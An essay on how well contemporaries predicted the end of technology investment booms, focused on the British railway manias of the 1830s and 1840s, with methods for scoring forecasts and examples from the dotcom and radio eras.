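# How Well Contemporaries Have Predicted the End of Technology Investment Booms

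## What a forecast of the end of a boom has to get right

Investors sometimes pour money into a new technology, and into the shares of the companies building it, well before the technology has earned much. The British did it with railways in the 1830s and again in the 1840s. Americans did it with radio and electric power in the 1920s and with the internet and telecommunications networks in the 1990s, and since 2023 investors in much of the world have been doing it with artificial intelligence. Such a period is a mania, whether or not it ends badly. Some manias are bubbles, in which prices rise a long way and then fall far enough to undo much of the rise. The fall is a crash if it is large and happens within a stated period, for example 40% within two years.

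People living through these booms published predictions about them. Some said the end was near, some said it would be ruinous, and some said there would be no end. Their record bears on how far to trust current predictions about AI, but judging it takes care because a sentence like "this will end badly" combines several claims.

### Too high, when, and how far

Someone forecasting the end of a boom may try to answer up to three questions: whether prices or spending are too high, when they will start to fall, and how severe the fall will be. A forecaster who answers one of these well may not answer the others well.

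Shares are overpriced if they cost more than the companies' future profits will justify, and nobody can observe future profits. Some cases still look easy, such as eToys, an online toy shop that Goldfarb and Kirsch describe in *Bubbles and Crashes*. In February 2000 investors valued it at $7.7 billion, 35% more than the established chain Toys "R" Us, although its revenue for all of 1999 was $30 million, which Toys "R" Us took in a single day. eToys shut down thirteen months after that valuation. Most companies in a boom are harder to judge, and a fall in price doesn't prove that the earlier price was foolish, because a reasonable bet can also lose money. Even after internet shares had collapsed, Laurence Meyer, a governor of the US Federal Reserve during the boom, thought it was very difficult to spot a bubble in real time. He said in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Tech Boom* that this one was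 especially hard to see because a genuine rise in productivity came with it.

An investor who correctly judges that stocks are overvalued can still be ruined by acting too early. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble bursting* describes a fund manager who kept his clients out of the dotcom mania. They withdrew so much money that he had to close the fund on 30 March 2000, two days after the bubble burst by the magazine's dating.

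Severity covers both how far prices fall and how much damage spreads to lenders, firms and the wider economy. An article in Financial History (2021) argues that the economic consequences of bubbles vary a good deal and depend mainly on how vulnerable the financial system is when the bubble bursts. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict the month and size of a fall in shares and still be badly wrong about how severe the recession will be, or whether there will be one.

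### How to score a call

A call is a dated public statement that a boom will end, or that it will not. Scoring a call requires its date, the event it predicted and the period it allowed for that event. Once the outcome is known, a warning can also be scored on its lead time, which is the gap between the warning and the peak in prices. Comparing the warning-day price with the later low shows whether an investor would have gained by heeding the warning.

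Many forecasts cannot be tested because they leave out the event or the period. The Yale economist Robert Shiller gave both in 1996, when he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would lose value after inflation over the decade to January 2006. With a few weeks of the decade left, Project Syndicate's *Semi-Rational Exuberance* could say plainly that he was wrong. The investment firm GMO (2026), by contrast, expects the AI bubble to deflate when confidence gives out "sooner or later", with a major stumble for the economy and a severe decline in valuations. This forecast is fairly specific about severity, but it sets no deadline, so the passage of time could never show it to be wrong. GMO did say that the usual signs of a major top, such as a collapse of the most speculative shares, were not yet evident, so readers at least know what the firm was watching for.

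When a forecast names no period, scorers tend to choose their own, and the verdict depends on that choice. In a speech in December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility that "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices, but he gave no date. The market peaked three years and three months later, in March 2000. According to Fortune (2025), Greenspan later said that anyone who left the market because of his speech would have missed another 80% of gains, and the magazine put the figure closer to 100%. The S&P 500 then fell 49% by 9 October 2002, the NZ Herald reported. Using Fortune's figure, an index at 100 on the day of the speech would have risen to about 200 and fallen back to about 102, so a listener who sold at once and bought back at the very bottom would have come out roughly level, before interest and dividends.

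Others have scored the same speech quite differently. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel looked at the returns ten years later and, in *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered*, answered "decidedly no" to whether the market had been irrationally exuberant. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* uses a different index, the technology-heavy Nasdaq, and a different end date, February 2009, in the middle of a financial crisis. By then the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, was 21% below its level on the day of the speech. Both calculations may be correct, but each result depends mostly on the end date, so the forecaster should be the one to set the period.

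If a forecaster gave no deadline, two years is a defensible default. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, studied American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. They counted a fall of at least 40% within the next two years as a crash, and kept the window short so that a crash in 2000 wouldn't make a bubble call from 1996 correct. They admit that the rule is harsh. An industry that loses 20% a year for four years ends up down 59%, but it doesn't count as a crash because it has fallen only 36% after two years.

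### A worked case

Suppose an index stands at 100 when a columnist warns that it will crash within two years. It climbs to 250 over three years, then falls for two years, to a low of 80 in one case and 130 in another.

The index crashes in both versions, falling 68% from its peak of 250 in one and 48% in the other. In both, the lead time is three years and the columnist got the timing wrong, because the index was still rising when the two years ran out. But a reader who sold at 100 benefits from the warning only if the low is 80, when she can buy back five shares for every four she sold. If the low is 130, she can buy back only ten for every thirteen, even though prices have nearly halved from the peak.

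This comparison favors the columnist, since hardly anyone buys back at the exact low. Interest helps the seller somewhat. At 5% a year, 100 in cash grows to about 128 over the five years, which almost closes the gap to 130, though she has also missed five years of dividends. A short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, does much worse. At the peak he owes shares worth 250 that he sold for 100, and he has to cover the difference of 150 or close his position at a loss. If he closes it then, he gains nothing from the later fall to 80.

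A crash can leave prices either below or above their level when the run-up was first identified. In the data of Greenwood and colleagues, computer hardware shares first met the test for a large run-up in March 1999. They rose another 113% over 17 months and then fell 68%, to about a third below their March 1999 level. Precious metals shares met the test in December 1979, rose another 108% in nine months, and then fell 48%, a crash that still left them slightly above their December 1979 level.

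A very early warning can fail even when an enormous crash follows, because prices may never fall back to where they were when the warning was given. On 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public, the Nasdaq closed at 1,005. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that it rose to 5,132 in March 2000 and fell to 1,185 in September 2002, a loss of nearly 77%. Even then, it was 18% higher than on Netscape's first day. They also cite an index of four hundred dotcom shares that rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000 and lost 80% in the next nine months, which still left it at twice its level at the end of 1997.

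### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A hit is a forecast of a crash that happened within the period the forecast gave, or within a reasonable period if it gave none. A false alarm is a warning that was not followed by such a crash. The columnist above raised a false alarm by the terms of the forecast, even in the version where selling was profitable. Accuracy and profit are judged separately, and a forecaster can succeed at one without the other.

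A forecaster's hits mean little without the base rate, which is how often the event happens in general. Of the 40 run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues found between 1928 and 2012, 21 crashed within two years. Someone who predicted a crash every time would have had 21 hits and 19 false alarms, and someone who never predicted one would have been right 19 times. Neither approach takes any judgement, so a forecaster has to do better than both to show skill.

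The base rate also depends heavily on how a bubble is defined. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) covers the whole American market and counts a bubble only when prices give back the entire preceding gain, a much stricter test than a 40% fall. Of 394 cases in which the market rose 50% or more over three years, 50, or about one in eight, had reversed completely within five years, while 144 had risen at least another 50%. An earlier study of stock markets around the world, *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), estimated a chance of about 10% that a market would give back its gains after doubling. The starting odds for a warning about the whole market are therefore quite different from those for a warning about one industry.

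These counts are less reliable than they look because the cases are not all independent. The 394 cases are overlapping monthly windows, so a single event such as October 1929 appears in many of them, and Goetzmann and colleagues say that precise odds for the most extreme rises are closer to anecdote than evidence. Several of the 21 industry crashes also belong to the same two episodes, the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

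### Why the famous calls are a bad sample

Most people know the record of boom forecasts through a few celebrated warnings. Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Shiller, doubts that anyone can predict bubbles. He said in NPR's *What's A Bubble?* (2013) that after a crash, reporters find somebody who predicted it, "and that person gets anointed," but nobody checks the person's earlier predictions to see whether it was luck. Fama said he would be convinced if Shiller, who is known for his warnings about the dotcom and housing bubbles, called the next ten. Shiller thought he probably could, if he lived long enough. A career spans only two or three big bubbles, which is too few to separate skill from luck.

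Someone who predicts a crash often enough will probably be right at some point by chance. Suppose crashes happen at random, in one year out of ten on average. Someone who predicts a crash every January will be wrong nine times in ten, but has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten years and an 88% chance in twenty. A careful forecaster who knows the odds never says that a crash is likely in any given year, and so never gets credit for predicting one.

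Denrell and Fang (2010) make this argument formally in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single signal predict them more often, so an accurate extreme forecast may be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. The finding suggests that one spectacular success is weak evidence of skill, but it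 doesn't show that everyone who gives a bold warning has poor judgement, and three years of quarterly inflation forecasts are quite different from predicting a stock market crash.

Forecasters themselves help select which forecasts are remembered, because they are less likely to republish those that held up badly. The financial columnist Jason Zweig told readers in May 1999 not to buy internet shares, which went on to lose about 90% between early 2000 and 2002. More than 15 years later he posted the column again because it had held up so well. In *From the Archives*, Zweig says he doesn't often feel that way about his old work. He also warns against hindsight bias, the habit of thinking that what happened was obvious beforehand.

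Booms are selected in a similar way, since people usually call a rise a bubble only after it has crashed. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by an average of more than 65% a year for another three years. Anyone who warned against them in 1978 is not remembered for it. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the usual histories of bubbles to a study of Triple Crown winners' diets that ignores what the losing horses ate. To avoid this problem, they studied 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, including ones that set off no speculation. A study of forecasts likewise needs to count forgotten warnings as well as remembered ones.

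### Prices, spending and demand

A forecast about a technology boom may concern share prices, capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as track, cable, data centres and chips) or demand for the technology itself. These can move in different directions at the same time. Share prices can turn in a day because they rest on expectations. Capital spending is slower to stop once firms have signed contracts and started work, so it often peaks later. Demand can keep growing through both peaks. Forecasts therefore have to be judged by an index level for prices, yearly outlays for spending, and a measure such as passengers, subscribers or traffic for demand.

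If a scorer lumps the three together, the wrong people get the credit. A sceptic who wrongly says that nobody will want a new machine can seem to have been right when its maker's shares collapse. The opposite mistake, being right about the technology but wrong about the shares, is more expensive. Buyers of dotcom shares were right that the internet was going to be big, but the Nasdaq took until January 2018 to regain its March 2000 value after inflation. Investors in radio made the same mistake. A share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Goldfarb and Kirsch find that, allowing for dividends, it did not regain its 1929 price until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television.

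The telephone went through a smaller version of this. Late in 1883 Theodore Vail, the general manager of Bell, told shareholders that the telephone business had passed its experimental stage. He was right about the telephone, but the shares fell from $296 in March 1883 to $150 by the summer of 1884, perhaps because of a continuing fight over Bell's patents. At the end of the decade they were still only at $200 to $230.

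## British railways in the 1830s, when the doubters were wrong

In Britain's first railway boom, share prices peaked in April 1836, construction spending peaked in 1839, and revenue was still climbing in 1845. Many well-informed people predicted that investors would lose their money. Share prices were consistent with that prediction for several years, but by the mid-1840s most of the lines started during the boom were paying dividends. In *This time is different*, the mathematician Odlyzko (2010) describes the episode as giant, wildly speculative and profitable, and offers it as a counterexample to the belief that manias always end in ruin.

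### One successful line

The boom grew out of a single 30-mile railway between Liverpool and Manchester, which opened in September 1830. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, recounts that its promoters started before they had decided whether horses, locomotives or fixed engines hauling ropes would pull the wagons. They expected to earn their money from freight, and one early prospectus did not mention passengers. The line cost two and a half times the first estimate of £510,000. It still made money because almost everyone who had travelled by coach switched to the train and many other people started to travel.

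Promoters elsewhere revised their forecasts within weeks. In October 1830 the backers of a line from Edinburgh to Glasgow expected passengers to bring in £17,600 a year. By December, after the first financial results from Liverpool and Manchester, they expected £48,000. (The line opened in 1842, and passengers paid £82,300 in the year to June 1845.)

Much longer lines followed, including one of 111 miles from London to Birmingham. Each needed an Act of Parliament so that the company could buy land from unwilling owners. Parliament authorized 201 miles in 1835, 956 in 1836 and 544 in 1837. At the end of 1835 only 338 miles were open nationwide and none of the great trunk lines was open, so investors were extrapolating from a few short railways. Some of the proposals were silly. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, mentions sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives, and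 quotes the Edinburgh Review's observation that two, three or four rival companies often set out to join the same two towns.

### Shares bought by instalment

Railway shareholders paid for their shares in instalments. The London and Southampton Railway, which later became the London and South Western, sold shares with a face value of £50 and took a deposit of £2 on each. After Parliament approved the line, the company issued a "call" for another £3 or £5 every few months as the work went on, until shareholders had paid the full £50. Anyone who bought a share before then took on the remaining calls.

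Under this arrangement, a small change in a railway's prospects could cause a large percentage change in its share price. Suppose investors expect a finished £50 share to be worth £54. With £2 paid and £48 still to pay, it should sell for about £6, ignoring interest, and the original subscriber has tripled her money. If they come to expect £46 instead, she would have to pay somebody £2 to take the share. Odlyzko reports that some sellers did pay buyers to take their shares. Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found that the market of the 1840s priced part-paid shares much like futures contracts, in which a buyer agrees now to pay a fixed price later.

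A shareholder who stopped paying could be sued or lose the shares. Campbell gives the example of the Cheltenham and Great Western, which issued 7,500 shares and had only 5,693 left by 1843. Shareholders had forfeited the rest, almost a quarter of the total, by not paying calls on them.

Payment by instalments also explains why railway investment rose from £3.3 million in 1836, when share prices peaked, to £11 million in 1839. Shareholders could have voted to abandon their lines, and many must have wanted to during the depression of 1837 to 1843. But they had already invested large sums and owed the remaining instalments, and they completed nearly all of them.

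By the end of 1843, investors had put about £70 million into British railways, when Britain's yearly output was around £500 million. The same share of American output when Odlyzko was writing, about $15 trillion, would be roughly $2 trillion. The $2 trillion figure overstates the boom's intensity because it is based on many years of spending but only one year of output. In the two heaviest years, 1838 and 1839, railway spending was about 2% of national output, which Odlyzko converts to $300 billion a year, still a large amount for one new technology.

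### What the doubters said

The doubters could point to a recent disaster. In the mid-1820s the British had lent £25 million abroad, mostly to new Latin American governments, and almost all of those loans defaulted. An index of the mining shares from the same boom eventually lost more than 99% of its value. On 2 April 1836 The Spectator noted that people were comparing the railway speculation to "the bubble mania of 1825". It thought the public was subscribing for shares too eagerly to have rational grounds.

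Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that Parliament was uneasy as well. In March 1836 the Marquess of Lansdowne told the Lords that railway bills then before the Commons involved more than £28 million. A month later Sir Harry Verney asked for a royal commission to separate genuine projects from "mere stock-exchange bubbles", but the Chancellor of the Exchequer objected. When the idea came up again in February 1837, the minister Charles Poulett Thomson replied that railways were best left to the people who risked their capital in them, subject to severe scrutiny of each bill.

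In the forecasts that Odlyzko collects, the doubters were right about cost. Early in 1836 the Athenaeum, a London weekly that generally favored railways, called the estimates "far below the mark" and doubted that the promised income would arrive for years. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on steam power, warned investors that construction always cost more than the estimate. Final costs on most lines were about double the estimates.

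The doubters were wrong about how much would get built. Lardner thought that completing all the proposed lines might take fifteen or twenty years, but it took about seven.

Most of those who doubted that railways would be profitable were wrong in the end, though some were right for a long time. The weekly John Bull, known as the railways' chief enemy, said at the end of 1835 that many passengers on the Liverpool and Manchester were riding out of curiosity and that few other routes would attract enough traffic. The economist John Stuart Mill wrote in April 1836 that it seemed absurd to suppose that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton could be profitable. Both were very profitable by the end of 1843. Sir Henry Parnell, a politician and an expert on roads, wrote in 1838 that only a few lines were likely to give any return.

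Odlyzko judges the economist John Ramsay McCulloch "almost completely wrong" too, which seems harsh. McCulloch wrote early in 1837 that probably fewer than half the projects would pay a worthwhile dividend, "at least for some considerable period", and most did not pay one for about six years.

Mill's article came out in the month that the railway share index peaked. He was writing about profits rather than share prices, and he was wrong about profits, but an alarmed reader who sold that month could have bought back at a lower price for years afterwards.

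### What the lines cost and earned

The historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 estimates for six railways with their 1843 results. The six held about a sixth of all British railway capital, and Odlyzko adds their figures together.

| | Estimate, 1836 (£ thousand) | Result, 1843 (£ thousand) | Result as % of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 5,687 | 11,597 | 204 |
| Passenger revenue | 613 | 554 | 90 |
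| Goods revenue | 433 | 287 | 66 |
| Running costs | 461 | 320 | 70 |
| Profit | 585 | 520 | 89 |
| Profit as % of construction cost | 10.3 | 4.5 | 44 |

The companies therefore earned nearly the profit they had promised, but on twice the planned capital. Promoters had talked of dividends of 10 to 15%, so even half of that was an acceptable return for shareholders.

The revenue forecasts were accurate partly by luck. Traffic takers, who made them, counted the coach passengers between the two ends of a proposed line and assumed that the railway would double the number. Passenger numbers grew far more than that, but most passengers made short trips between intermediate stations and paid less. The two mistakes roughly cancelled out. Odlyzko thinks that by 1845, after two more years of growth, revenues were within 5 or 10% of the 1836 estimates, and he calls this accuracy astounding. The forecasts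 were less accurate for individual lines than on average. In 1843, revenue on the six railways ranged from 60% to 106% of the forecasts, and the Glasgow to Ayr line, which was not among the six, was still 36% short in 1844–45.

### Who made money

As an example, Odlyzko follows a single £50 share in the London and South Western from June 1835, when its owner had paid £10 and the market valued it at £5.50. For most of the next two and a half years the market price stayed below what she had paid. He assumes that she paid every call and took up every new share the company offered her. By the end of 1843 she had paid £95.50, almost twice the £50 she originally committed to, and her shares were worth £172. Her dividend for the second half of 1844 was £4.62, an annual rate of 9.7% on her money. An owner who paid only the calls on the original share would have gained less, about 50%, with a yield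 of 8%.

These calculations ignore the time value of money. If the average pound was invested five years before the end of 1843, gains of 80% and 50% are about 12% and 8% a year. Government bonds paid about 3%, so the result still holds. However, Odlyzko says that this company did better than most.

The best evidence for a more typical line is the average dividend on 52 established railways, all dating from the 1830s. It rose from 4.3% of paid-up capital in early 1843 to a peak of 7.3% in July 1847. Investors at the time wanted at least 4% a year from shares. Assuming five years of construction without dividends, each £100 invested would have had to grow to £122 to provide that return. The average dividend was 3.5% of this larger sum in 1843 and 6% at the 1847 peak. By this measure, an ordinary railway share was a slightly poor investment in 1843 and became a good one only around the middle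 of the decade, about eight to ten years after the boom.

Many shareholders sold before then. By January 1840 a large group of the principal lines, excluding the three best established, had raised £18 million from shareholders, but the market valued their shares at £14.9 million. A Bristol and Exeter share on which the owner had paid £40 was worth £15. Odlyzko acknowledges in a note that people who sold because they had lost faith or could not find the cash for the next call often lost heavily. The buyers of those shares did very well. In the abstract of the journal version, Odlyzko says that "original investors" made above-market profits, but he was more exact when he told Harford that the mania "was a success, in the end, for those investors who persevered".

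The verdict should also account for the schemes that failed. Parliament had authorized about 2,200 miles by 1837, and about 2,000 were in service by the end of the depression, so few approved lines disappeared. But many other schemes never reached Parliament, and their subscribers could lose their deposits. *This time is different* gives no total for those losses. The Economist estimated in 1845 that investors had paid £23 million in deposits on all the companies of the 1834–37 boom, including those outside railways, so the losses on railways that never reached Parliament must have been only part of that. John Bull's guess that more than half of the schemes would fail may have been right, since it included many that existed only as a prospectus.

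Most of the new joint-stock banks and other domestic companies of those years soon failed, and several American states defaulted on money they had borrowed in Britain. An investor who had bought a little of everything in 1836 would not have considered it a success. Railways were the part of the boom that succeeded, which would have been hard to predict. McCulloch had doubted both railways and steam carriages for ordinary roads, and he was right about the carriages.

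Odlyzko's end date also makes his case look stronger. He values the shares between the end of 1843 and 1845, when interest rates had fallen and the next boom was lifting prices towards their 1845 peak. In the collapse that followed, the index fell below its 1840 low. Dividends are a better test than share prices here, and on dividends he is right that the lines of the 1830s were profitable before the new boom began.

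The claim that a wildly speculative mania paid is correct, but patient railway shareholders earned a decent return rather than a spectacular one. The mania also included a real collapse in prices, unlike the booms in modern samples that never crashed. The investment manager Jeremy Grantham studied 28 manias and found that prices had returned to trend every time. Odlyzko accepts that railway shares had done so by the early 1840s, but he objects that a study of prices leaves out everything investors spent after 1837 and what they eventually earned from it.

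The doubters also worried that so much building would damage the wider economy. A severe depression did come, but Odlyzko blames bad harvests and the collapse of trade and lending between Britain and the United States. Even in the worst of the depression, railway companies were spending more than 1% of national output a year, which he argues probably kept it from being deeper.

### What it did to the doubters

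By 1845 people were citing the railways of the 1830s as a reason to build more. That April The Economist wrote that railways were the only schemes of 1835–36 to come through the bad years without disastrous losses. In September a letter in The Times listed 27 old companies, some of them worth more than double their original value, and called them "triumphant successes".

Critics of the 1840s railway boom seem to have concluded from the previous one that a sound line would pay once it opened. In the 1830s, critics had asked whether enough people would ride the trains. Odlyzko finds that this question almost vanished from public debate in 1845 and 1846, when critics asked instead whether the country could raise the money to build so much so fast. They warned that shareholders would again have to sell at a loss when companies demanded further payments on their shares. Supporters found this laughable,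 because the people who had sold at low prices around 1840 had been wrong to sell.

People also came to believe that traffic on the early lines had exceeded all expectations. This was true of passenger numbers but not of revenue, and anyone with a railway newspaper could have worked that out from the published dividends and costs.

There is only circumstantial evidence that the doubters lost influence because their earlier predictions had failed. Odlyzko says nobody can establish for certain why the question of demand faded, and good harvests, low interest rates and rising prices would have made people less willing to listen to any sceptic. But some individual cases are suggestive. Mill, who had thought it absurd that two railways could both pay, invested in railways himself in the 1840s. Richard Cort, a pamphleteer for the canal interests, had insisted in the 1830s that the Liverpool and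 Manchester was paying its dividends out of capital. He was silent at the height of the next boom, and after it collapsed he published another pamphlet saying he had been right all along.

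## The British Railway Mania of the 1840s

At the end of 1843 Britain had 2,044 miles of railway, and many well-informed people thought the network was nearly complete. James Walker, president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, had already advised young engineers not to count on finding work in Britain. In September 1843 The Economist wrote that "most of the great lines in England are already executed". Over the next five years Parliament authorized almost 10,000 more miles: 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 and 371 in 1848. The lines of the 1830s were paying good dividends, and investors wanted similar returns.

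Some people did expect a boom. John Fullarton, who wrote on money and banking, warned in mid-1844 that another bubble was bound to come, probably in foreign railways. But Odlyzko found nobody who foresaw anything on the scale of what followed.

### Prices, deadlines and spending

Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845. Odlyzko's index, which covers a small number of established lines, fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 late in 1849. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) uses a daily index that peaked on 8 August 1845 and stayed close to that level for two months. It had lost 18% by the end of November and reached its low on 19 April 1850, 66% below the peak. If Odlyzko's index had fallen at a steady rate, it would have been down about 38% after two years, so the collapse might just miss the modern threshold of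 a 40% fall in two years.

In the autumn of 1845 the harvest was poor and the potato disease appeared. In October the Bank of England raised its discount rate, the interest it charged on short-term lending, partly to restrain railway speculation. Promoters who wanted Parliament to consider a railway in 1846 also had to lodge plans by 30 November, so those without money and engineers by the end of October had no chance of meeting the deadline. The rush for new shares would have stopped then whatever the Bank did. Promoters lodged about 800 schemes, and Parliament passed 272 railway bills in the 1846 session.

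Railway spending peaked two years after share prices. As in the 1830s, shareholders paid by instalments, and in 1847 they put about £44 million into railways, when the national budget was about £50 million. A financial panic that autumn barely slowed this spending. Even in 1850, with shares near their lowest, they spent more than in any year before 1845, because finishing a line for a small return was better than abandoning it for none. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the York and North Midland Railway had originally cost £50 and had once reached £120. When she described them in a letter at the end of 1849, they were at £20.

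Railway shares fell to their lowest price of the decade in 1849, so anyone who sold during the boom could later have bought them back for less. Every warning therefore passes the test of comparing the share price on the day of the warning with the later low, at least before dividends, which would have mattered a good deal to someone who sold in 1843 and waited six years. This test makes the critics of the 1840s look better than most, but it doesn't show whether they understood what was going to happen.

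### What the critics predicted

The Times opened its campaign with an editorial on 1 July 1845, asking where all the money for the projected railways would come from. Shares peaked 38 days later on the daily index, and a reader who sold on the day of the editorial avoided a loss of about two-thirds. The timing was excellent, although the paper had expressed unease about railway schemes in its business column since at least late 1844. It also gave no date for a collapse, and prices held up for three months after the editorial.

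The reasoning in The Times was less good. The paper thought Britain lacked the capital, labour and materials to build so much so quickly. In a later leader it predicted that not one in ten of the new projects could be completed for years to come, and that fewer than half of those would pay their first shareholders more than government bonds. One in ten was a fair guess, since promoters had registered 1,428 railways by the end of October 1845, Parliament passed 272 railway bills the following year, and only about half the mileage authorized during the boom was open by 1851. Odlyzko thinks contemporaries would have taken "first shareholders" to mean the people who had sold in despair around 1840, before their lines paid, and so would not have read the second part as a forecast of heavy losses. He found no clear prediction in The Times before early 1847 that most railways would be unprofitable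 once running.

In March 1846 The Times wrote of a railway system with £1,000 million of capital and £50 million of income in thirty years' time. Reaching that total meant investing about £33 million a year, which is what shareholders invested on average from 1846 to 1849. The Times was objecting to plans to spend £70 million a year or more, but even the rate it regarded as reasonable was enough to ruin shareholders.

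James Wilson, who founded The Economist and wrote nearly all of it, made the best economic case against the boom. On 4 October 1845 he estimated that Britain saved about £60 million a year for all new investment. He argued that if railways took too much of this, wages, prices and interest rates would rise, as they had during the Napoleonic Wars. Some readers thought he meant that £60 million could safely go into railways alone. Wilson never warned that finished railways might not pay. In the second half of November, when shares were already falling, he advised owners of established lines to hold on. Someone who followed that advice from the end of November until the market's low lost 59%, measured by the daily index.

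James Morrison, a Member of Parliament and possibly the richest man in the world, worried that railways would make too much money. He wanted the government to limit their charges so that they earned 6 or 7% on capital, and the industry, which expected at least 10%, attacked him for it. His long-range forecasts were remarkably good. In an 1846 pamphlet he said that in 20 or 30 years railway profits might match the interest on the national debt, about £28 million a year, which at a 5% return implied £560 million of capital. Railway capital reached £560 million in 1872, and profits reached £28 million in 1875. In his last speech in Parliament, in 1847, he said that half the authorized lines could never be built, and about half never were. Yet he told the same Parliament that railways offered higher profits than other uses of capital. It seems not to have occurred to him that shareholders expected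 railways to earn by about 1851 the profits they would not reach until the 1870s.

Dionysius Lardner, the lecturer who had warned about construction costs in the 1830s, came closest to seeing the real problem. He had by then lost much of his reputation by doubting that steamships could cross the Atlantic. In October 1846 the Edinburgh Review published his anonymous survey of the world's railways. In about 200 of its 25,000 words, he calculated how much traffic the authorized lines would need. Existing lines took in about £3,000 a mile each year and earned an average profit of about 5%. If all 9,000 miles then authorized did as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He then wrote that the subject opened many curious views but that he had no room to pursue them.

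By Lardner's ratio, railways would have needed to take in about £54 million a year to return 10% to investors. They took in about £6 million in 1845 and only about £15 million in 1852. Lardner left his readers to draw the conclusion, and hardly any did. Odlyzko found one British editor who reprinted the passage, without comment, and at least two Americans who understood it. The survey appeared 15 months after share prices peaked, too late to help anyone sell at the top, but before the heaviest year of construction, when many shareholders still owed most of their instalments.

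McCulloch, the economist who had doubted the railways of the 1830s, wrote in mid-1846 that a "very large proportion" of the schemes Parliament was likely to approve would almost certainly ruin their backers. He had given similar warnings since 1832, so his readers had some reason to discount this one. The Era, a small weekly for publicans that mostly covered sport and theatre, had a better record. Its railway columnist had urged shareholders to hold on through the depression of the early 1840s, which was good advice. The Era was then the first publication Odlyzko found to warn of a new bubble, and it predicted ruin for the new schemes. But it gave no figures, so a reader in 1845 could not easily have known that its opinion was more reliable than anyone else's.

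### The author of *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*

Charles Mackay should have been well placed to recognize a mania. In 1841 he published a book on popular delusions that investors still read, with chapters on the Dutch tulip mania and the South Sea Bubble. From September 1844 to mid-1847 he edited the Glasgow Argus, a small newspaper, and almost certainly wrote its editorials. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) examines those editorials.

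Mackay was cautious at first. In November 1844 he guessed that scarcely a third of the schemes then advertised would come to anything, which was too low. By the following autumn he was among the boom's most extreme supporters. On 2 October 1845, with share prices still near their peak, he wrote that people who sounded the alarm had exaggerated the danger. He argued that the South Sea scheme had rested on nothing, but "with Railways the foundation is broad and secure." He hoped the excitement would last until railways had entirely replaced horse and coach traffic. That would have taken a network of 100,000 miles or more, and Britain's never reached 25,000.

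He did say that some schemes were fraudulent and would ruin their shareholders. In December 1845 he advised Scottish promoters with poor plans to return investors' deposits and try again the next year. But he never stopped believing that railways in general would be profitable, and he seems never to have tested this belief with figures, although he drew up financial projections for a daily newspaper he hoped to start.

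Mackay and The Times can be compared directly on one short-term forecast, the total deposits that railway companies had to place with the government before Parliament would consider their bills. In December 1845 The Times warned that the deposits would come to £35 million, more than the financial system could bear. In January Mackay put them at £6 million, or £7.5 million at most. The actual figure was about £15 million, and the companies paid it without trouble. The Times's forecast was about 2.3 times the actual figure, and Mackay's was at most half of it. The Morning Chronicle, which had forecast £10 million, or £15 million at most, was closer than either.

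When Mackay revised his book in 1852, he added a footnote saying that the South Sea project had remained the greatest British example of commercial gambling until the Railway Mania of 1845. He did not mention what he had written during the mania. He had compared railways to earlier bubbles, seen correctly that railways were real and useful, and made the understandable mistake of concluding that their shareholders were safe.

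### The sum that sceptics could have done

Investors in the 1840s hoped for dividends of about 10% a year. Companies expected running costs to take about 40% of revenue, leaving 60% for shareholders. To pay 10%, a railway therefore needed yearly revenue of about 16.7% of its construction cost (10 divided by 0.6). The table uses industry-wide figures from Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, and adds a last column showing revenue as a percentage of construction cost.

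| Year | Miles open | Construction cost per mile (£) | Revenue per mile (£) | Revenue as % of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | 35,700 | 3,280 | 9.2 |
| 1845 | 2,536 | 35,000 | 3,470 | 9.9 |
| 1846 | 3,142 | 31,800 | 3,300 | 10.4 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 31,700 | 2,870 | 9.1 |
| 1848 | 5,127 | 34,200 | 2,560 | 7.5 |
| 1849 | 5,996 | 35,200 | 2,100 | 6.0 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 35,200 | 2,080 | 5.9 |
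| 1851 | 6,890 | 35,100 | 2,220 | 6.3 |

Revenue never came near 16.7% of cost, even in 1845 and 1846, when most lines connected large towns and had been open for years. An investor who expected 10% from a new branch line had to believe it would do much better than the main lines had.

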